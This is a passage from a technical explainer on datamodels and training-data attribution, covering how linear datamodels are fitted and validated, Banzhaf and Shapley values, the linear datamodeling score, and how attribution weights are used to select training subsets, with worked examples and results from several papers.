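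Some of the weights that LASSO leaves non-zero may still be noise. To filter these out, Lin and colleagues add a dummy column, which statisticians call a knockoff, for each training example. The dummy is sampled in the same way as the real column but has no effect on training, so any weight on it must be noise. They compare each real weight with its dummy's weight and set the cutoff so that only a small share of the selected examples should be false discoveries.

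Lin and colleagues tested the whole method by poisoning 20 of about 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photos and trying to find them using about 2,500 models. On average, 95% of the photos they flagged were poisoned, and they found 59% of the poisoned ones. With 50 poisoned photos and about 12,500 models, the figures were 97% and 54%. Both tests used far fewer models than training photos, but the attack is designed to concentrate influence in a few examples, and finding those is much easier than ranking the rest.

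### The error that no linear fit can remove

Some error would remain even with unlimited runs, because training examples interact. Saunshi and colleagues studied this error using harmonic analysis, which splits a function into uncorrelated parts. Here the parts are a constant, one term for each training example, one for each pair, and so on up to the whole pool. They proved that when each example is included independently, the best linear datamodel captures the constant and the single-example terms exactly, so its mean squared error is the combined size of all the other terms.

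Suppose two photos are nearly identical, and the output is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the best linear fit has a constant of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 for each photo. It predicts 0.25 with neither photo, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625, a third of the output's variance, and more runs can't reduce it.

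The simplest way to measure this leftover error is to fit a datamodel and test it on new runs, which can take on the order of d/ε² models for an accuracy of ε. Comparing models trained on overlapping pairs of subsets instead takes on the order of 1/ε³. For ε = 0.1 and d = 50,000 photos, these come to 5 million and 1,000 models, ignoring constants that could be large. The second method's requirement grows quickly as ε shrinks, reaching on the order of a million models at ε = 0.01. If the weights are sparse, LASSO also needs far fewer than 5 million models, so the difference between the two methods may be smaller than these estimates imply.

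Saunshi and colleagues also suggest why the leftover error might be small in practice. Models trained on two large training sets that share only some examples usually behave alike, and the researchers prove that a function with this kind of stability must be close to linear. This explanation is only partial, because a constant function is also perfectly stable.

A small average error on random subsets also does not guarantee an accurate prediction of the effect of removing a chosen group of examples. Saunshi and colleagues' bound on the extra error grows exponentially with the size of the group. At α = 0.5, removing 20 examples multiplies the bound by about 1,000. This is a worst case, and they point out that in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments the effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples removed, or more slowly.

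### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Datamodel weights are closely related to the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, both from game theory. An example's Banzhaf value is the average effect of adding it to a subset of the other examples, with every subset counted equally. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that ordinary least squares over all possible subsets gives exactly these values. A linear datamodel fitted without a penalty, at an inclusion probability of 1/2, therefore estimates the Banzhaf values.

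*Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) estimates Banzhaf values much as a datamodel is fitted, by solving the regression on a sample of the subsets. It also mentions an older regression whose estimates all differ from the Banzhaf values by the same unknown constant, much like the ambiguity in the pool of four.

The Shapley value also averages an example's effect over subsets, but it gives every subset size the same total weight. Very small and very large subsets count for much more than they do in the Banzhaf value. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed it as a fair way to value people's data. Under their conditions for fairness, an example that never changes the result gets a value of zero, two interchangeable examples get the same value, and values for separate performance scores add up. The number of training runs needed to compute it exactly grows exponentially with the size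 of the pool, so they estimate it by adding examples one at a time in random orders.

In the pool of four, the Shapley and Banzhaf values both give the true effects, because the examples don't interact. Feldman and Zhang compare their estimator, at half-size subsets, with the Shapley value, but they describe an average over uniformly random subsets, which is the Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out effects, by contrast, are not the coefficients of any natural linear regression, according to *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025).

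Only the ranking of examples matters for choosing data, and it should change little when training is repeated with new random seeds. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) proved that, among a broad class of measures including Shapley and leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value requires the most noise before two clearly different examples can swap places. The paper also reports computing values for 20 CIFAR-10 photos five times, changing only the training seeds. The average rank correlation between repeats was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf.

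But a stable ranking isn't always the most useful one. When Wang and Jia used the values to find mislabelled examples, Banzhaf values did best on six of 13 datasets, including CIFAR-10, while Shapley values did better than Banzhaf values on four.

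## Testing the predictions against new training runs

Weights that fit the original runs well may still predict new ones badly, so Ilyas and colleagues trained more networks to check. They started with new random subsets, the easiest case, and then used training sets from which they had removed important images.

### Fresh random subsets

For the first test, Ilyas and colleagues drew new subsets of CIFAR-10 in the same way as before, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the margins for each target photo. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and average margins was above 0.99. (Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.)

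This correlation is calculated over all the target photos together, which makes a high value easier to reach. Some photos are easy and others hard in almost every run, whatever the training subset. Suppose the margin's variance between photos is 50 times its variance between subsets for a single photo. A datamodel that ignored the training subset and always predicted a photo's average margin would then have a correlation of √(50/51), or about 0.99. The points for three randomly chosen photos, plotted separately, still lie along a line, so the actual datamodels did better than ignoring the subset.

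For a single photo, training noise limits how high the correlation can go. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this noise for similar networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. For the typical photo, the variance between runs on the same subset was about 3.4 times the variance due to the choice of subset. Averaging R runs divides the noise variance by R, so even a perfect prediction of the average output has an expected correlation of only

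1/√(1 + 3.4/R)

with the measurements. This comes to 0.48 for single runs, 0.77 for five runs per subset, 0.92 for 20 and 0.98 for 100. By this estimate, 0.99 is out of reach for a typical photo even with 100 runs, so part of the pooled figure must come from differences between photos. The limit also makes the rank correlation of 0.320 that LASSO reached with 100,000 models look better. If each of the new outputs came from a single run, a perfect datamodel would have managed only about 0.48.

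Correlation also doesn't measure whether predictions are the right size. If predictions that were right on average were all raised by 2, the correlation would not change, but the mean squared error would rise by 4. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also compared the squared error on new runs with the lowest error any datamodel could achieve, given the noise in training.

### Deliberate removals

Someone choosing data will train on a subset that is far from random, so a harder test is to remove particular images and retrain. The effect of removing a group R from the training set S is a data counterfactual:

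E[f(x; S)] − E[f(x; S without R)]

A linear datamodel predicts this effect as the sum of the weights of the removed images, since everything else cancels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the groups by five rules. Two used the datamodel, taking the images with the highest or lowest weights. The other three took the images rated most relevant to the target by rival methods, namely influence functions, TracIn, and distance in a trained network's internal representation. The first two of these methods use gradients. The groups ranged from 10 to 1,280 images, or 0.02% to 2.6% of CIFAR-10. The targets were 300 test photos from CIFAR-10 and 100 from FMoW.

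They trained 20 networks after each removal and averaged the margins, except that groups chosen by the rival methods on CIFAR-10 got ten. The comparison point was the average margin of networks trained on all the data, 10,000 of them for CIFAR-10 and 500 for FMoW. The results were:

| | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| FMoW | 0.90 | 0.94 |

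This is stronger evidence than the first test gave, because the weights might not have carried over to these training sets. The regressions used only subsets with 50% of the images (75% for FMoW), while these training sets kept at least 97% of the images and left out a deliberately chosen group.

These correlations are also pooled over groups of very different sizes and over both helpful and harmful images, and effects that vary this widely are easier to predict. But the correlations were even higher within each of the five rules, so differences between the rules don't explain the result. Averaging mattered here as well, since the points were much more scattered with one network per removal, and the correlation rose as the number of networks increased to 20.

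### The smallest removal that flips a prediction

Ilyas and colleagues then used the weights to ask how few training images they would have to remove before the networks got a given test photo wrong. They define "wrong" as an average margin below zero, which is not quite the same as most of the networks being wrong. Trying every possible group is out of the question, so they used the datamodel to guide the search:

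1. Remove the 10 images with the highest weights for the target, train 20 networks on the rest, and average their margins.
2. Repeat with the top 20, 40 and so on, doubling up to 1,280.
3. Interpolate between these results to estimate the number of removals at which the average margin reaches zero.
4. Add 20% to that number as a safety margin, remove that many images, and retrain to check.

Testing the eight sizes takes 160 training runs per photo, or 48,000 for the 300 CIFAR-10 test photos in the experiment. Retraining confirmed the flip for 92% of the photos with the safety margin and 67% without it.

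Removing fewer than 40 training images, less than 0.1% of the training set, was enough to flip the prediction for 20% of the photos. The same search guided by the best rival method needed more than 600 images to flip 20%, and retraining confirmed the rival estimates for only 60% of the photos. For the median photo, Ilyas and colleagues report under 200 images in the introduction but 250 or fewer in the results. They equate both figures with 0.4% of the training set, which is 200 images.

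All these numbers are upper bounds, because a smaller group that the datamodel missed might also flip the prediction. The search can work even if the sizes of the weights are off, because it measures the actual margins by retraining and only needs the datamodel to rank the right images near the top. Another estimate does rely on the sizes, adding up the highest weights until they exceed the photo's average margin. It requires no further training, and its results correlated strongly with those from the full search.

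In a variant of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the top-weighted images but relabelled them with the incorrect class that the networks ranked highest for the test photo. For half of the test photos, mislabelling 35 training images was enough to flip the prediction. Removal required far more images, presumably because mislabelling trains the network on false information instead of only taking evidence away.

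### Stress tests

Ilyas and colleagues also looked for cases where the predictions would fail. In the case most relevant to data selection, they removed the 2,560, 5,120 and 10,240 highest-weighted images, up to about 20% of CIFAR-10. The overall correlation stayed high, but the predictions became less exact. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so the larger removals may have taken out much of the target's own class, and fixed weights would probably not give exact predictions there.

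Another test removed between 20 and 2,560 images chosen at random from those with a weight of zero. The margins barely changed, so any small effects that LASSO had left out did not add up to a large one. However, 2,560 images are only 5% of the pool, and small helpful and harmful effects could cancel in a random group. The result doesn't show that one could safely drop most of the zero-weight images at once.

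The predictions were less accurate for groups that TracIn or influence functions had marked as harmful to the target, though the correlation remained high. Removing these groups changed the margin much less than removing those chosen with datamodels, and small effects are harder to predict and measure.

All these tests used networks trained on the full dataset for comparison. To check whether that mattered, Ilyas and colleagues removed a group and trained on a random half of what was left. The weights predicted these effects too, which suggests that they don't depend on one exact training set.

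Finally, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the removals with ResNet-18, a larger network than the ResNet-9 used to fit the weights. The predictions still correlated with the measured effects, though less closely. Some of what the weights measure must therefore be a property of the data that affects both networks. This is encouraging if the goal is to estimate weights on a small model and use them for a larger one, but the evidence is limited because both are residual networks, trained on the same photos with the same settings.

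### The linear datamodeling score

Other ways of estimating influence also assign a number to each training example, so researchers needed a common test for them. In *TRAK* (2023), Park, Georgiev and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They considered it too subjective to look at the top-ranked examples, and too computationally demanding to compare estimates with true leave-one-out effects or Shapley values. They also considered tests on tasks such as finding mislabelled data too dependent on the task.

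To compute the score for one target example, draw m random subsets of the pool, train on each, and record the average output. Then predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which compares only their rankings. If δ is the difference between a subset's two ranks and there are no ties, it equals

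1 − 6 Σδ² / (m(m² − 1))

A method's LDS is an average over many targets. Since the ranking is done separately for each target, a method doesn't score higher for correctly predicting that some photos are easier than others.

In a small invented case, the pool has four examples, A, B, C and D, and we train on every pair. Method P gives them the scores 3, 1, 0 and −1, and method Q gives them 1, −1, 3 and 0. The table shows the measured margins and each method's predictions.

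| | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured margin | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Prediction from P | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Prediction from Q | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

P swaps the top two pairs and ranks the rest correctly, so Σδ² is 2 and the LDS is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. Q ranks CD second when it is last and makes several other mistakes, so its Σδ² is 28 and its LDS is 0.2. P's predictions are too large for some pairs and too small for CD, but this does not lower its LDS, which depends only on the order.

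Park and colleagues' standard test uses 100 random half-size subsets, five networks per subset and 2,000 targets. On CIFAR-10, datamodels fitted to 5,000 models scored 0.199, while TRAK, their gradient-based method, scored 0.271 using 20 models. Both scores are far below 0.99 because they measure something harder. The datamodels score is also low because 5,000 models are very few for estimating 50,000 weights. With enough training runs, datamodels outperformed TRAK. Park and colleagues call datamodels an "oracle" for this score because the regression directly fits the quantity being tested.

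Training noise also lowers the LDS. With five runs per subset, a perfect method would score about 0.77 for a typical CIFAR-10 photo. Noise was a much smaller problem when Vary and colleagues fine-tuned language models. It caused 0.19 times as much variance as the choice of subset did for BERT on a question-answering dataset, and 0.39 times as much for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. An LDS of 0.4 may therefore represent better predictions on one dataset than on another.

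Vary and colleagues estimate the noise between training runs from as few as two runs per subset and remove its effect from the correlation. This let them reproduce the usual five-run score with a fifth to a half as many training runs. They also correct a bias that comes from using few subsets. For a true score of about 0.27, the expected error is roughly 0.003 with 100 subsets but 0.05 with four.

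Even so, the test takes a lot of computation. Park and colleagues' version requires 500 training runs before anyone has selected any data, and *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) describes such tests as too computationally demanding to be practical for tuning a method's settings. The software library described in *Bergson* (2026) computes the linear datamodeling score (LDS) from hundreds of retraining runs. For large models, it offers a substitute that needs no mass retraining and checks whether an attribution method can find the training facts that logically imply a given answer.

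### Why a good score may not find good data

In the invented example, P has a far higher LDS than Q but ranks AB first, when the best pair is AC. Q ranks AC first, although it gets most of the other pairs wrong. The LDS averages over the whole ranking, but someone selecting data needs only the top of it.

With four examples, the mistake has little effect, and the test includes the best pair. In a large pool, the best subset is very different from the random ones. Suppose the weights for 50,000 photos followed a normal distribution centred on zero. The total weight of the best half would then be about 180 standard deviations above the average for random halves. If only 400 of the weights were non-zero, the gap would still be about 16 standard deviations. A hundred random subsets would include none that extreme. A training set that far from the average may have lost whole kinds of image, and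 the effects may no longer add up.

Heidari and colleagues found that a model can predict random subsets better than the linear datamodel but do worse on a deliberate removal. In their arithmetic task with 24 groups of training data, a model that allowed for combinations of up to three groups cut the relative error on random subsets from the linear datamodel's 0.669 to 0.271. But when they removed every group that taught a relation the questions needed, its typical error was 6.3, against 2.7 for the linear datamodel. On a 12-group version of the task, by contrast, three models that differed in how well they recovered the interactions were about equally good at picking a useful subset.

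Tests on random subsets can also underestimate the influence of common data. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) makes this point about image generators that learn attributes found in over half of the training photos. Removing a random half of the data still leaves many photos with the attribute, and the generator may need only a few of them, so its output hardly changes. The output may change sharply once enough of those photos are removed.

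Researchers still use the LDS, and newer methods have reached much higher scores. With all training randomness fixed, Ilyas and Engstrom scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. They removed a random 1% of the data each time, so even these near-perfect scores are little evidence of how well the method would predict the results of training on a carefully chosen tenth of a pool. Tests on random subsets also can't establish how much errors in the weights matter when selecting a small subset.

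### Larger models and the missing explanation

The most convincing tests, which involved deliberately removing training examples and retraining many times, used small image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 photos are 32 pixels square, and the FMoW networks classified only about a third of their test images correctly. Park and colleagues fit datamodels in larger settings, but tested them only on random subsets. Datamodels scored 0.344 for BERT after 20,000 fine-tuning runs, and 0.145 for ImageNet classifiers after 30,000 training runs. Nobody has repeated the search for the smallest flipping group on a large language model trained from scratch, presumably because it takes 160 runs per target.

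The method would be easier to trust on untested models if someone could explain why a weighted sum works. Ilyas and colleagues leave this question open but suspect the answer depends on how large networks behave during training. The stability argument from Saunshi and colleagues gives only part of the answer. For 56% of the 1,000 test photos they examined, stability was below 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, too low for their theorem to guarantee a close fit. Stability was lowest for photos with a margin near zero, whose classification is most likely to flip when the training data changes.

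## Choosing a training subset from the weights

The goal is to choose the k training examples that give the lowest average loss on a target task. Trying every subset is impractical, since even a pool of 100 examples has about 17 trillion subsets of size ten. A linear datamodel reduces the search to sorting the examples by weight. But this assumes that each example makes a fixed contribution regardless of which others are chosen, which leads to some predictable mistakes.

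### From a search to a sort

*DsDm* gives the derivation. Suppose the task has n target examples, and target j has a linear datamodel of its loss, with weights θⱼ and constant cⱼ. The predicted average loss after training on a subset S is

(1/n) Σⱼ (θⱼ · 1_S + cⱼ) = θ̄ · 1_S + c̄

where θ̄ is the average of the n weight vectors and c̄ is the average constant. The constant is the same for every subset, so the best subset of size k is the one whose entries in θ̄ have the smallest sum. These are simply the k lowest entries. If a subset contains an example with a higher entry than one it leaves out, swapping the two lowers the predicted loss. For datamodels that predict margins, the rule keeps the k highest entries instead.

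The table shows invented weights for five training photos and three target photos. A negative weight means that the training photo lowers the loss.

| Training photo | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Truck | Average, horses | Average, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.5 | 0.15 | −0.4 |
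| E | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.15 | −0.1 |

When limited to two photos, the rule keeps A and C for the first horse, B and C for the second, and D and E for the truck. For both horses together it keeps A and C, and for all three targets it keeps C and D. Photo C helps with all three targets, though it is not the best photo for any one of them.

The average also lets one target with large effects outweigh the rest. Keeping C and D should lower the truck's loss by 1.8 but the horses' losses by only 0.2 and 0.1. Keeping A and C would lower the horses' losses by 0.9 and 0.5 but the truck's by only 0.1. A plain average is therefore unsuitable if the goal is to help the worst-served target.

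With ordinary least squares, averaging the weights across targets gives the same result as fitting a single datamodel to the average loss. This isn't true of LASSO, which sets small weights to zero for each target separately. An example that helps every target slightly could therefore get an average weight of zero. Fitting one datamodel to the average loss reduces this risk.

As in the pool of four examples, fitting on subsets of a single size leaves the zero point of the weights partly arbitrary. This does no harm when k is fixed, but it affects which examples get dropped if the aim is to remove every one that looks harmful.

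*DsDm* selects data using only some of a task's examples and tests the trained model on the rest. Otherwise, a good result might only mean that the selected data suits those particular examples.

### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates are the simplest case in which the effects of training examples aren't additive. Suppose the pool contains two copies of a photo, and training on one or both improves the output by v. If the experimenter includes each example independently with probability α, a copy adds v when the other is absent, which has probability 1 − α, and otherwise adds nothing. With unlimited runs, each copy therefore gets a weight of v(1 − α).

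| | Cost of removing one copy | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted at α = 0.1 | 0.9v | 1.8v |
| Predicted at α = 0.5 | 0.5v | v |
| Predicted at α = 0.9 | 0.1v | 0.2v |
| True | 0 | v |

At α = 0.5, the datamodel happens to predict the effect of removing both copies correctly, but it still predicts that a second copy adds v/2 when it adds nothing. Suppose an unrelated photo adds 0.4v. If the rule can choose only two photos, it keeps both copies and gains v, although one copy and the unrelated photo would gain 1.4v.

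At α = 0.9, the rule undervalues the copies instead. The predicted loss from removing both is 0.2v, but the actual loss is v. With a budget of one photo, the rule selects the unrelated photo, worth 0.4v, over a copy that would add v.

Larger groups make this worse. With n copies, each has a weight of v(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so at α = 0.5 each of ten copies gets v/512. Their weights add up to only about 0.02v, and the rule may well drop all ten. Deleting duplicates before fitting the datamodel would fix this for exact copies, but a pool can also contain hundreds of different photos that teach the model the same thing.

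*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) studies this problem with eight training points in clusters of three, two, two and one. Classifying a cluster's test points correctly is worth u, and the model does so if the training set contains at least one point from that cluster. The Banzhaf values, which are the datamodel weights at α = 0.5, are u/4 for each point in the cluster of three, u/2 for each point in the clusters of two, and u for the single point.

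With a budget of five, the rule keeps the single point and both pairs. It drops the cluster of three and gets 3u, although four points, one from each cluster, would give 4u. Shapley values divide a cluster's worth equally among its points, so they also penalise large clusters. If the test set has the same mix of clusters as the training set, every point gets the same Shapley value, so the ranking is arbitrary.

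Brajovic and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10, where they ranked photos by Banzhaf values estimated from either 1,000 or 10,000 models. Both rankings did better than random choice until about half the photos had been removed. After that, the ranking based on 10,000 models did much worse than random choice, while the one based on 1,000 models stayed slightly better. This is probably because more accurate weights reproduce the bias against large clusters more closely, while the noise in less accurate weights leaves some points from every cluster in the training set.

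### Fitting at one size and choosing at another

A weight fitted at α = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 describes the effect of adding a photo to about 25,000 others. Someone who keeps 5% of the pool will train on only 2,500 photos, and different photos may be the most useful additions to a set that small.

In the example of the ten copies, changing α reverses the ranking. At α = 0.5, a photo with no duplicates that adds 0.1v has about 50 times the weight of each copy. At α = 0.05, each copy has a weight of 0.95⁹v, or about 0.63v, well above the photo's 0.1v. Choosing a 5% training set with weights fitted at α = 0.5 would therefore discard the whole group of copies, even though it is the most important group to represent at that size.

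Ilyas and colleagues note that a datamodel is not guaranteed to predict accurately for subsets unlike those it was fit on, which is part of the reason they estimated datamodels at several values of α. Their main removal tests kept at least 97% of CIFAR-10, so the high correlations in those tests are weak evidence of how well datamodels predict the effect of keeping only 5%.

A single sorted list also limits which subsets can be chosen. Its top 5% is always part of its top 10%, but the best small training set need not be part of the best larger one. Brajovic and colleagues chose sets containing 5%, 10% and 15% of the data, then added examples to each set or removed them. In what they call an extreme example, accuracy peaked at the size each set was chosen for and fell steeply at smaller and larger sizes.

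They also ranked examples by how much a model needs to memorise them. Removing the highest-ranked examples initially improved accuracy, but when little data remained, it was better to keep those examples.

Fitting the weights at a matching α would help, but it requires new training runs for each very different budget.

### Picking the extremes of noisy estimates

Even if the effects added up perfectly, the estimated weights would overstate the benefit of the examples the rule picks. Each estimated weight is a true effect plus an error, and examples tend to rank at the top partly because their errors were favourable.

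Suppose the true benefits follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent of them, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average true benefit of examples with a given estimate is then

estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the errors are twice as large as the true effects (σ = 2τ), only a fifth of the estimated benefit is real. The top 5% of the pool would have an average estimated benefit of 4.6τ but a true average of 0.92τ. With a perfect ranking, the true average would be 2.06τ.

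The selection is still useful, because it gets about 45% of the possible gain. But the predicted gain is five times too large, which makes it unreliable for deciding how many examples to keep or whether the selection was worth doing. Shrinking every estimate by the same factor would correct the average size of the predictions without changing which examples the rule picks. To improve the ranking, the experimenter needs better estimates, either from more runs or from pooling information across examples or targets.

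A selection can vary considerably with the random seed. Brajovic and colleagues repeated their own selection method, which starts from weights of this kind, with 25 seeds at six budgets of up to 30% of the pool. On average, 15.4% of the examples were chosen with more than half of the seeds at one or more budgets. If every seed had led to the same choices, the figure would have been at least 30%. Some of this variation may be harmless, since swapping one near-duplicate for another changes little.

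### Removing the examples that hurt a minority group

The rule should work best when it removes a modest share of the data and the removed examples are harmful. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues used it this way in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024). Their method, Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), looks for training examples that reduce a classifier's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. They estimated the weights from gradients with TRAK, averaging over 100 models trained on the full dataset.

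One test used CelebA-Age, which consists of celebrity photos labelled "young" or "old". The training set had 40,000 photos of young women and old men but only 10,000 of old women and young men, so a classifier could lower its average loss by using gender as a clue to age.

1. For each group in a small labelled validation set, average the weights over the group's photos. The output here is the log-odds of the correct answer, so a positive weight is good.
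2. Combine the group averages, giving group g a share proportional to exp(ℓ_g), where ℓ_g is the classifier's current loss on that group.
3. Remove every training photo whose combined score is negative, and retrain.

If one group's loss is 1.0 and another's is 0.2, they get shares of 69% and 31%, so the score favours the group with the higher loss but still includes the other.

The table gives the lowest accuracy on any group for each of the four datasets. The last column shows the best result from three other methods that also use group labels for the whole training set, which D3M doesn't need.

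| | Ordinary training | D3M | Best rival with all group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 76.0% | 77.7% |

For CelebA-Age, D3M removed about 10,000 photos, while balancing the groups would have required removing 30,000. Many of the photos with the worst scores had the wrong label. When Jain and colleagues instead removed every photo in the five worst-scoring categories, such as young people with grey hair, accuracy on the worst-served group reached only 68.4%, so the weights of individual photos were useful for more than finding suspicious categories.

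Cutting at zero removed slightly more photos than was best. We might expect this if several harmful photos teach the same shortcut, because removing some of them changes the effect of the rest. Searching for the best number to remove by retraining would avoid the problem but would take more training runs.

These results are good evidence that additive weights can be used to find harmful examples. But D3M kept about four fifths of CelebA-Age, so the task did not require building a small training set that still covered everything.

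### Choosing demonstrations for robots

In *DataMIL*, Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2026) selected a much smaller share of the data. They wanted to train a robot's policy, the model that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Their task had only a few demonstrations, so the rest of the training data had to come from a large archive of other recordings.

Dass and colleagues predicted the policy's average loss on held-out demonstrations of the task. The robot's success rate is the more natural output to predict, but measuring it requires running the robot after every training run. On four simulated tasks, selecting data by predicted loss gave only slightly lower success rates than selecting it by predicted success.

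For MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks, they estimated the weights by retraining. The archive mixed expert demonstrations with about three times as much data from a learning agent that succeeded 21% of the time. Each random subset included a tenth of the archive, the same fraction they kept when selecting the top recordings. The resulting policies did about 10% better on average than those trained on data chosen by the best rival method, which selected recordings similar to the demonstrations.

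Retraining was impractical for the larger policies in their other experiments, so they used metagradients, which measure how the trained policy's loss responds to small changes in the weight of each training example. They computed these through only the last part of training. They repeated the calculation 20 to 30 times, changing the included data in response to each result, and averaged the scores, which makes them less dependent on one starting dataset.

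The gains were larger on real robots than in simulation. On ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, policies trained on the selected data had an average success rate of 37.8%, compared with 36.4% for the best similarity method and 27.7% for training on everything. On real robots, the average over four settings was 61.0%, compared with 40.0% for the best competing method and 30.9% for a random selection of the same size. The real-robot policies were trained on 0.5% to 1% of the archive, which included no recordings of the target tasks.

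The real-robot gain is impressive, but it was measured with only 14 to 39 trials per setting and one training seed. In the easiest setting, a similarity method had one more success than DataMIL in 14 trials. On a smaller set of five LIBERO tasks, DataMIL had a clear advantage when it kept 5% or 10% of the data, but not at 20% or more, where every method had probably included most of the useful recordings.

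Dass and colleagues also reduced noise by scoring groups of examples. In a large archive, training uses each moment of a recording only a few times, so the effect of one moment is hard to measure. They scored whole recordings in the real-robot archive and 15-step stretches in LIBERO. Larger groups give steadier estimates, but the experimenter must keep or drop the good and bad moments in a group together. In LIBERO, 15-step stretches worked better than 30-step stretches or whole recordings.

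### Capping the credit

None of this prevents the rule from filling the budget with examples that all help the same targets. Brajovic and colleagues address this by keeping the weights for each target separate until the selection. Let Tᵢⱼ be the estimated effect of training example i on target j, so that all the weights together form an attribution matrix. With the default settings, their method chooses the subset S of size k that maximises

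Σⱼ min(κ, Σ_{i in S} Tᵢⱼ)

The inner sum is the total credit that the chosen examples get for target j, and κ is a cap. Once a target reaches the cap, more examples that help it add nothing, so the method looks for examples that help other targets.

In the case with eight training points, a cap of u/4 makes one point from any cluster enough for that cluster's targets. The best four points are then one from each cluster, as they should be. Without the cap, the method would be the same as summing each example's weights and sorting by the total.

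With the cap, an example's value depends on what else is in the subset, so sorting no longer works. Brajovic and colleagues solve a linear program instead. To make it tractable, they allow it to include fractions of examples, then keep the k examples with the largest fractions. The cap κ defaults to the largest entry in the matrix plus k times the average entry, so it rises with the budget.

The weights come from retraining 5,000 small models on random subsets, including each example with probability 0.03. The tests covered six datasets with 1,000 training examples each and six budgets between 5% and 30%, for 36 comparisons. The method gave the best accuracy in 24 of them with default settings and in 28 after tuning for each dataset.

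The results for CIFAR-10 show where the cap matters:

| Share of data kept | 30% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 57.3% | 42.0% | 31.5% |
| Ranking by Banzhaf values | 59.2% | 43.8% | 33.2% |
| Linear program with a cap | 59.8% | 52.5% | 43.1% |
| Optimisation with influence functions | 57.9% | 53.0% | 45.6% |

The cap makes little difference with 30% of the data, but with 5% it adds about ten percentage points to the accuracy of plain ranking. The last row shows an earlier method that gets its weights from gradients and also chooses the subset as a whole. It did slightly better at the smaller budgets, although Brajovic and colleagues gave it an advantage by reporting its best result from any budget setting.

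CIFAR-10 was one of the datasets where plain ranking worked better. In the full results, ranking by Banzhaf values did worse than random choice in 24 of the 36 comparisons. This is strong evidence against using plain ranking to select small training sets, at least with weights fitted to correctness.

The linear program's results still depend on how the weights were fitted. On the nomao dataset, its default version did worse than random choice at the larger budgets. Each of the 5,000 models had trained on only about 30 examples, and most of the estimated weights were close to zero. Raising the inclusion probability to 0.1 and lowering the cap solved the problem.

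The cap also can't represent examples that are useful only in combination. Brajovic and colleagues acknowledge that the entries in the matrix aren't really additive, and suggest including interactions in future work.

### Allowing for combinations

Heidari and colleagues tried this with datamodels obtained by retraining, using tensor networks, which describe interactions among many groups of data with relatively few parameters. In the version of their arithmetic task with 12 groups of training data, a question required three relations, and two groups taught each one. A useful choice of three groups therefore had to include one for each relation, which only eight of the 220 possible choices did.

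They fitted several datamodels to the results of 160 training runs, computed a Shapley value for each group from each datamodel, and kept the three groups with the highest values. The figures are averages over ten kinds of question and two training seeds:

| Datamodel | Choices that covered all three relations |
|---|---|
| Linear plus a tensor network | 60% |
| Quadratic ridge regression | 45% |
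| Tensor network alone | 40% |
| Linear | 35% |
| Cubic ridge regression | 20% |

The difference between 60% and 45% is 12 successes against nine, out of 20. Any method that gives each group one score can also be expected to produce mediocre results, because the two groups that teach the same relation are interchangeable and their correct scores would be equal. If the three relations also mattered equally, all six useful groups would tie, and picking three of them at random would cover every relation 40% of the time. Even a perfect datamodel has this problem if the experimenter reduces its predictions to one number per group.

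The ranking of the methods also changed with the number of runs. With 64 runs, cubic regression succeeded 75% of the time, and with 96 runs, a kernel method led with 65%. Using Banzhaf instead of Shapley values at 160 runs lowered the combined model's result from 60% to 40%, below the kernel method's 50%. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the number of training runs and the attribution rule. They chose to highlight 160 runs only after seeing the results.

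Ranking whole subsets worked much better. Heidari and colleagues used the same 160 runs to predict the outcome of each candidate set of four groups. The top choice covered all three relations in every case for the cubic, kernel and tensor-network models, in 90% of cases for the quadratic model and in 65% for the linear one. A set of four can include one wrong group and still cover all three relations, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for sets of three. Still, the cubic model's rise from 20% to 100% suggests that the datamodel contained much of the useful information and that it was lost in the individual scores.

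A computer can instantly check all 495 sets of four that can be chosen from 12 groups, but it can check only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets of 50,000 separate photos. Estimating the interactions between those photos would also take far more training runs than estimating one weight per photo.

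## What the retraining costs and when a filter repays it

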